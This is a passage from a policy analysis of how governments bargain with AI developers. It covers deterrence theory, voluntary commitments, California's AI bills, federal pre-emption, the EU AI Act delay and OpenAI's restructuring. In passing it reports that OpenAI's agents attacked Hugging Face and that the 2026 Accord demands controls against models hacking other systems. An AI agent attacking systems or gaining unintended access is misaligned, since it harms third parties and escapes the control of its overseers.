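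Levine and Ohanian call appeasement a sign of strength in this case, which is true in a limited sense. Developers can't tell a strong regulator from a weak one by watching it wait, because both wait. But a regulator whose threat is firm enough to deter the 80 doesn't need to prove its strength by punishing minor breaches.

In a *separating equilibrium*, only strong regulators punish the minor breach, so a developer that escapes punishment learns that the regulator is weak and goes on to the serious breach. This can happen when punishing is much harder for weak regulators than for strong ones, and weak regulators can abandon a threat without much embarrassment. Deterrence partly fails even before anyone is punished, because developers that would have respected a firm threat commit the minor breach to find out whether the regulator is strong. Levine and Ohanian see Kosovo in the late 1990s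 this way. Serbia tested NATO with a series of provocations, and after NATO responded with a bombing campaign, no larger attack followed.

What others infer from a concession therefore depends partly on how hard it would be for the outsider to back out of its remaining threats. A regulator that doesn't penalize a late safety report will look weaker if it can choose whether to penalize dangerous deployments than if a statute requires it to.

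Munich fits more than one of these accounts. Levine and Ohanian see Chamberlain as committed to punishing a second attack, since Britain declared war over Poland. They explain Hitler's attack by classing him as someone no threat could deter. But if Munich convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight, the concession itself undermined the threat. Britain's declaration of war is compatible with both explanations.

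### Why powerful challengers meet resistance

An outsider that expects a concession to bring more demands will resist the first demand harder. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models this with a challenger that makes a demand, goes to war if the target refuses, and may later make another.

Suppose a developer and a regulator are dividing control worth 1, and the developer has a 50% chance of winning a fight. Fighting reduces a tough regulator's payoff by 0.1 and a weak one's by 0.3. In a single dispute, a weak regulator would give up as much as 0.8, because it expects only 0.2 from fighting. Now suppose a second dispute may follow, worth half as much today. If the weak regulator concedes the first, the developer learns that it is weak and takes 0.8 of the second. If it fights, the developer mistakes it for a tough regulator and asks for only 0.6. Fighting therefore saves the weak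 regulator 0.2 of the second dispute, which is worth 0.1 today, so it refuses any first demand above 0.7.

States usually make threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that this is partly because giving in damages the target's reputation. A challenger could make up for that damage by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength makes it harder for the challenger to judge how much is needed.

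Powerful challengers also take bigger risks. If a fight lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, the developer makes the larger demand only when it thinks the chance of facing a tough regulator is below 50%. Suppose the developer grows stronger, so that a fight lowers its payoff by 0.05 and hurts either type of regulator a fifth more than before. It will then make the larger demand whenever it thinks that chance is below 59%, so it will meet more refusals.

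The evidence for this is mixed. Sechser cites a database of 210 attempts at coercion between 1918 and 2001, but as he describes the result, threats succeed less often when the *target* is stronger. Most people would expect that, and it doesn't support his theory. His other evidence fits better, since challengers with an advantage in nuclear weapons tended to fail more often. The political scientist Matthew Cebul and his co-authors argue that power makes threats easier to believe but makes it harder to believe they will stop. They cite a review of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete success.

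Both regulators and AI developers face this problem. A regulator may refuse a fast-growing developer a small exemption because it expects the developer to ask for a larger one later. A developer may fight a modest reporting law because it expects a licensing law next. The side making the demand could reduce resistance by limiting what it can ask for later. For example, legislators could state in the reporting law that it gives the regulator no power to require licenses.

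### Do reputations for resolve exist?

Political scientists disagree about whether states judge each other by past retreats. The skeptics include Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press. In a 1996 book on crises between the great powers before the First World War, Mercer argued that governments tend to explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances and so seldom conclude that it lacks resolve. In a 2005 book, Press studied the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War confrontations over Berlin and Cuba, and found that leaders judged threats more by an opponent's current power and interests than by its record. Both books cover only a few crises, but they examine how leaders reasoned, which is the point in dispute.

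By contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo analyzed a large set of international disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their study covers many more cases, but its data don't show leaders' reasoning directly. A state that backs down may attract challengers because it is weak in ways the data don't capture.

Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, studied how much leaders care about their reputations. With Devin Caughey, he compared American behavior in conflicts under presidents from the South, where a "culture of honor" attaches more importance to a reputation for resolve, with behavior under other presidents. They found a substantial difference in the predicted direction, and it remained significant in many comparisons between matched presidents. Dafoe also compared leaders early in their time in office with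 the same leaders later. New leaders should care more about their reputations because they have less of a record and more time ahead. The results again fit his predictions, with relatively large effects.

Dafoe concludes that concern for reputation is an extremely important cause of war. He cites Ned Lebow's count, in which standing or revenge was the main motive in 73 of 94 wars. Dafoe's comparisons show that leaders act as if others will remember a retreat. This is compatible with Press's finding that others mostly look at current power, because leaders can care about their reputation even if it doesn't affect how others act.

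Sechser gives one reason reputations are hard to detect in crises. In his model, challengers ask for less when they think a target is tough, so tough targets may concede more often than weak ones. In the first version of the example above, a developer that is 60% sure that a regulator is tough makes the smaller demand, and the regulator always accepts. If the developer is only 30% sure, it makes the larger demand, and the regulator refuses 30% of the time. Someone who counted concessions would find that regulators with the better reputation gave in 100% of the time and the others 70%, and might wrongly conclude that reputation had no effect.

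The evidence is easier to reconcile if observers learn mainly from concessions made in circumstances like their own. Treisman's model implies this, since even a determined state gives way when it would lose too much by fighting. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after a 1983 attack on its troops in Beirut. Osama bin Laden later called the withdrawal a sign of softness, but Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American resolve. They had less reason to, because Lebanon mattered much less to the United States than its interests in Europe.

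### From states to regulators and firms

These findings apply only partly to AI. Regulators deal repeatedly with the same few leading developers, and no dispute is clearly the last. Selten's paradox depends on a known final round, so it is less of an obstacle to deterrence here. Developers can also predict how a regulator will treat them better from their own past dealings with it than from its treatment of a rival. Repeated dealings make it easier to enforce rules against a single firm.

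A concession to one company can also spread even if no one thinks the regulator is weak. If an agency exempts one developer from a testing rule, the others can argue in court or in public that they deserve the same treatment. The agency therefore has a reason to base an exemption on facts that few other companies share, and to write those facts down. States don't face the same legal risk when they make concessions to each other, because no court could order Britain to give France whatever it gave the United States.

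Some rival developers lose when a competitor gets what it wants, and may try to have the concession reversed instead of demanding the same for themselves. Elon Musk's lawyer promised to seek such a reversal after OpenAI's settlement with two attorneys general. In the models above, the second challenger never objects to what the first one got.

A regulator's reputation may also belong to the official in charge. Dafoe's second comparison assumes that leaders have reputations separate from their countries'. If the same is true of attorneys general, a concession by one official is weak evidence of how the next will act. The next official would also have a particular incentive to look tough in the first few cases. Developers would then have good reason to seek binding settlements from a lenient official before the next election.

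The same office can be lenient in one dispute and tough in another. California agreed not to contest OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and sued the company 13 months later over its safeguards. Developers would have been wrong to infer from the first decision that the state would never fight.

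## What followed when governments accepted promises or softened rules?

AI developers are likely to ask for more after a concession if concessions make them stronger or more ambitious, and to settle if their aims are limited. Since 2023 the White House, California and the European Union have each accepted promises from developers or weakened rules that would have bound them, so one can compare these predictions with what the companies did next.

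### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The Biden administration had no AI law to trade away, so it conceded little except its public endorsement. It also set up no way to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

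The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to protect their *model weights*, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

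Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well the companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

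The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section of the study gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

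A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated content partly because those that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a step toward meeting a commitment even if its other actions worked against that commitment.

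It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies earned credit for promising what they would have done anyway.

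The government still made rules despite the promises. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two months later, in a submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily give the federal government access and information in return for relief from state AI bills. In its own submission, Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on the most capable models. Anthropic's submission focused on other issues, such as the government's ability to test models for national security risks.

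OpenAI's position changed greatly between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, two months before the company signed the White House commitments, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. By 2025, OpenAI was offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for avoiding binding rules.

### The Accord of September 2026

The second set of White House promises came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In June 2026, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release. In August, officials met the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules but kept the rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump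 in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring lists in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026):

- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
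- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose their own. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

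Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and its text raises the possibility of making its terms law only "over time". The administration's concession was to endorse self-policing while many people were calling for legislation. But it did not promise the companies immunity. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them, and both its chairman and Trump stressed that they would enforce existing laws, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

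The signatories and the administration described the Accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished job. In the next round of bargaining, a legislator proposing an audit law can quote Amodei in its favor, and an opponent can quote Sacks.

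CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies set on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January.

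Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public checking. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can see whether a company has announced an auditor by 31 December. It also suits its signatories better, as nearly all of them build the most capable models. But it does little to allow public checking. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so an outsider could learn that an audit took place without learning what the auditor found.

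### California softens a bill and loses it

In early 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have set binding rules for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The original version would have created a state agency to oversee the rules and let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred.

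Anthropic wrote to legislators in July 2024 that it would support the bill if they dropped the new agency and most enforcement before harm, and instead held developers responsible for catastrophes they had not taken care to prevent. In August the legislature removed the agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general to seeking penalties after harm or when a threat was imminent. Legislators got no promise in return, so these amendments were a unilateral concession.

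On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent away. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, posted that California should probably pass it.

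Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

The amendments worked somewhat like the staged concessions discussed earlier, because they distinguished a developer with a limited complaint from those with a broader one. Anthropic had objected to specific clauses, which legislators could change. OpenAI objected to California regulating these risks at all, which no amendment could have resolved. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted no regulation, since a company can sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But legislators could have predicted from the type of objection which developers a softer bill might win over.

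### The lighter law that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require a way to shut models down, and Wiener dropped an audit requirement that was in an earlier draft.

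Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that without such a law, developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI had asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got part of what it requested, because California can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

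Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it focused on very large models, yet he signed SB 53, which also applies mainly to developers of such models. He more likely signed SB 53 because it imposed lighter duties and developers opposed it less.

California then returned to audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills introduced the year before, SB 813 on private bodies that would assess AI systems and AB 1405 on the auditors themselves. Crowell & Moring describes the laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors. That process doesn't itself require audits, but the state could build on it if it later decides to require them. Two years after the veto, California had recovered part of what it gave up when SB 1047 failed.

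### The campaign for federal pre-emption

While California was legislating, the technology industry and the Trump administration were trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) follows the campaign from July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The table adds details from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

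| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of their AI laws for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Some broadband money if their laws are "onerous", and the cost of federal lawsuits | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Power over how models are built, for three years | Published safety plans, audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
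| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Power to add duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports and independent review |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | More incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits where AI helps to build AI |

The terms for states and safety advocates mostly improved after the Senate refused the first offer. In 2025 the states would have given up their powers for nothing. A year later the House draft offered audits, fines and $300 million for a federal oversight agency. Under the terms on offer by late November 2026, a stronger state law would have survived. One can't attribute all of this to the Senate vote, because Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and the Hugging Face attack had made it harder to argue for no rules at all.

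The campaign against state AI laws also continued after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Five months after the vote, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have made developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

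Colorado made concessions under similar pressure. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. The federal effort against such state laws continued. Seven weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

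Developers wanted different things from this campaign. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Much of the lobbying came from trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose demands can be broader than those of any one member.

The industry's case for a national standard has some merit. By CCIA's count, legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Such conflicts are hardest on small companies. But CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 depends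 on its own assumptions about how quickly AI would spread. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to even a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Europe's code and its delay

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. It places one set of duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another on "high-risk" systems used for purposes such as hiring. The first set applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for violations until a year later.

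In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the general-purpose duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every measure.

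OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show its compliance another way.

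| Developer | SB 1047 as amended, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Musk favored passing it | Signed safety chapter only | Signed |

All five developers signed the Accord, the only document in the table with no legal force. This is what one would expect if signing required little of them, so an outsider learns little about a developer from its signature. A refusal to sign the EU code is more informative, though Meta's objections may have been more about copyright and legal uncertainty than about safety.

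In 2026 the EU softened the Act itself. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Duties for uses such as hiring had been due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies gained 16 months. The Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The amending law also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

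More than 40 European executives, including Mistral's, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in both sets of duties, but they got a shorter delay in only one. The duties for general-purpose models had started on time, and six days after the Omnibus took effect the Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The EU thus conceded much more to companies that build or use AI for particular tasks than to the developers of the underlying models. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether those developers will treat the delay as a sign that the rest of the Act is negotiable.

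### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a weak rule is worse than none, although both sides in these disputes tend to assume the opposite. The paper's model has three players: a regulator, a *generalist* that builds a general-purpose model, and a *specialist* that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

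The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Revenue is rβ₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. If the generalist gets a share δ of the revenue, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company, their profits are:

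- generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)².

Because the terms are squared, each extra step in safety costs more than the last, so the cheapest way to make a safe product is for both companies to do part of the work. The table shows the results when r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
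|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| At least 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| At least 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the final product has a safety level of 0.5. A legal minimum of 0.49 changes the outcome even though it is below that level. The generalist knows the law will force the specialist to reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops investing in safety and keeps its share of the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit and has no reason to exceed the minimum.

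With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety if it applies only to the specialist. In the worst case, safety falls by a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist keeps investing because it would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this way whenever both companies get some of the revenue. The problem is smaller when the specialist gets a larger share. If the generalist gets a fifth of the revenue, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire.

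The last row of the table shows why companies may want a binding rule. Both earn more with a safety level of 1 than with no rule, but they can't reach that level through a non-binding agreement. If the generalist invested 0.5 as promised, the specialist would earn the most by adding only 0.25, which would raise its own profit to 0.31 and cut the generalist's to 0.125. The generalist foresees this and doesn't invest. A law that binds both companies works as a *commitment device* because it prevents the specialist from stopping at 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why firms sometimes call for regulation.

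Anthropic gave a related reason for endorsing SB 53, but it described companies being tempted to cut back to compete with rivals, while in the model they are tempted to leave the work to a business partner. A law can solve either problem, but only if it binds the company that would otherwise cut back. The Accord can't do this for companies that doubt each other's promises, because any of them can abandon it without a legal penalty.

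The model doesn't support the claim that SB 53 or the amended SB 1047 would make AI less safe. Both put their duties on developers of large AI models, and in the model a weak minimum for the generalist alone doesn't change safety. The model also leaves out lobbying and assumes that companies obey the rule and that customers will pay for safety. Customers may pay for a chatbot that gives reliable medical advice, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

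The result is more relevant to pre-emption. The June 2026 House draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI, but not how developers build it. If Congress imposed that freeze and then weakened the federal duties that came with it, the remaining rules would fall mostly on specialists. Modest state rules on use could then encourage developers to do less themselves. The EU's delay does roughly the opposite by postponing duties for particular uses while keeping those on general-purpose models. That avoids the backfiring problem but postpones any gain from firm rules for both.

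### Did softening breed further demands?

Evidence that concessions encourage further demands should show that a developer demanded more than it wanted before, and that it would not have done so without the concession.

| Concession | What some developers sought next | Had they wanted it earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accepts promises, 2023 | Relief from state bills in return for voluntary cooperation | OpenAI had asked for federal licensing |
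| California amends SB 1047, 2024 | Defeat of the bill | Google and Meta had already objected |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Federal pre-emption | OpenAI had argued for federal rules in place of state ones |
| California passes the lighter SB 53, 2025 | Federal pre-emption | Yes, and Congress had already considered a moratorium |

OpenAI's change of position after 2023 fits the claim best. It asked for a licensing agency, found that the government would accept promises, and two years later wanted promises to replace state law. But in the same two years, Trump won an election on a platform of less regulation, Chinese developers became stronger competitors, and OpenAI came to need far more capital. Any of these could have changed OpenAI's position even without the 2023 promises.

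OpenAI's later positions don't show steadily escalating demands either. In a 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, it called for audits and incident reporting, which were both in the California bill it had opposed. The same year, it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for severe harm. A developer that wants predictable duties and protection from lawsuits could hold both positions, and outsiders would misread it if they treated every new request as a demand for less regulation.

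In the other rows of the table, the demand came before the concession. Google and Meta would probably have opposed SB 1047 whether or not legislators had amended it. A company would also seek pre-emption if states refused every concession, because strict state laws make a single federal rule more attractive. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, supporters of pre-emption tried again within months, just as they did after California made concessions. If demands return after both concessions and refusals, their return is weak evidence that concessions cause them.

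Colorado is the clearest case of a concession failing to end a conflict, but a federal agency took the next action there. At most, the case shows that conceding to one opponent doesn't satisfy another with its own reasons to continue.

### The case that compromise made laws possible

Supporters of compromise can point out that SB 53 created binding duties, which SB 1047 never did. Before SB 53, no American state had a law that made developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois later passed their own frontier safety laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would turn the requirements of all three state laws into federal law. Saxena also quotes California congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that both large developers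 and safety advocates now support disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

On this view, modest laws gave officials experience and accustomed developers to being regulated, which made stronger laws easier to pass. California's disclosure law came in 2025 and its audit laws a year later, which is consistent with this view. If the legislature had insisted on SB 1047, it might have faced a second veto and ended up with no law.

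Opponents can reply that legislators gave up the hardest parts of SB 1047 and have recovered only some of them. They can also point out that developers may have accepted the weaker SB 53 because they feared the return of SB 1047, which had come within one signature of becoming law. If so, the compromise depended on an earlier willingness to fight. The Hugging Face attack may also explain the 2026 laws, since it would have increased support for audits whatever California had done in 2025.

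### The missing comparisons

There are few cases where governments did not compromise, which makes it hard to choose between these readings. No state enacted a law as strict as the original SB 1047, so nobody can compare the effects of such a law with those of SB 53. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. Estimating what the promises achieved would require scores for the same companies before July 2023, and for developers that did not sign, such as xAI and Mistral.

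Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories had improved from 40% to 53% on these indicators, while similar companies that made no promise had improved from 30% to 41%. The promises would then account for at most two of the 13 points. If the other companies had not improved at all, the promises might account for all 13. A score of 53% measured only after the promises is compatible with both cases.

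The cases are also too few and too different to show what effect the concessions had. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing tools to developers' voluntary commitments, and warned that six cases can reveal patterns but not causes. If voluntary commitments fail, for example, the sample can't show whether that is because the most capable systems are hard to oversee or because the companies designed the commitments to be weak. The same problem arises here because governments may have softened rules where developers were already strongest.

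Connecticut and Colorado may eventually provide a better comparison. In May 2026, the month Colorado conceded, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, SB 5, and he signed it anyway. If companies and federal agencies later challenge Connecticut much more than Colorado, that would be some evidence that conceding reduces later challenges. If they press Colorado for further changes and leave Connecticut alone, that would support the opposite view. Either way, the comparison would be rough because the two laws differ in what they cover.

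## What did two attorneys general gain by letting OpenAI restructure?

Most of the concessions described so far went to a whole industry. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware bargained with OpenAI alone and got written conditions in return for not opposing its restructuring. California sued OpenAI 13 months later, so there is now some evidence of what those conditions achieved.

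### The old structure and OpenAI's first proposal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a *capped-profit* subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary's management and reserved the right to govern AGI if OpenAI built it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to put its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. If they neglect that purpose, only stockholders can sue. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder with its own staff and would have paid for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

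Not For Private Gain is a group of legal and AI policy advocates, including former OpenAI employees, that campaigned against the plan. The table draws on the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the old structure with the proposal and the final result.

| | 2019–2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
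| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | A minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2%, by press reports | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, then worth $130 billion |

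### What the attorneys general could have done

Both attorneys general had a say because a nonprofit holds its assets for the benefit of others. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities, including those from other states that hold assets there. Either could have objected and asked a court to block the restructuring. They could also have put pressure on OpenAI by delaying their decision, because its investors' $6.6 billion would turn into debt if it didn't restructure.

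The Delaware Department of Justice opened its review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The department attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They probably don't deserve all the credit, because advocates and former employees were also campaigning against the plan, and Elon Musk was suing.

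OpenAI did not concede that its first plan was unlawful. Ten days after changing it, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter that the company "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. OpenAI also mentioned, but did not try to settle, arguments about how far Bonta's authority reached and whether California or Delaware law applied. So an objection would probably have led to a long case that the states might have lost.

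### The conditions

Each state signed off on the restructuring in its own document, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 conditions across the two. Four matter most for safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
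- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, and within a year at least one more director must do the same.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

California also gets quarterly meetings with senior executives and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the company. It can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, and the California Attorney General's Office listed this commitment among its gains, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

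Some of these conditions are weaker than they look. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office signed, the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. California would get notice of a change to those shares' rights but could not veto it, so it would have to go to court to block one. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

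In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter one of the key things the state obtained. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not legally binding unless OpenAI puts it in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it has not done.

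### What the public lost

The nonprofit exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a much larger share of ordinary ones. OpenAI has not published the details of its profit caps, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the old terms would have given the nonprofit 2% of the first $1 trillion OpenAI ever paid to its owners, and everything after that.

If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would get $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. At $5 trillion, it would get about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once total payments exceed about $1.3 trillion. The public therefore gave up the most in the case the caps were meant for, where one company becomes enormously rich and powerful.

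The nonprofit will get an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This makes up for some of the loss, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the arrangement gives the nonprofit's directors a reason to prefer speed when caution would be safer.

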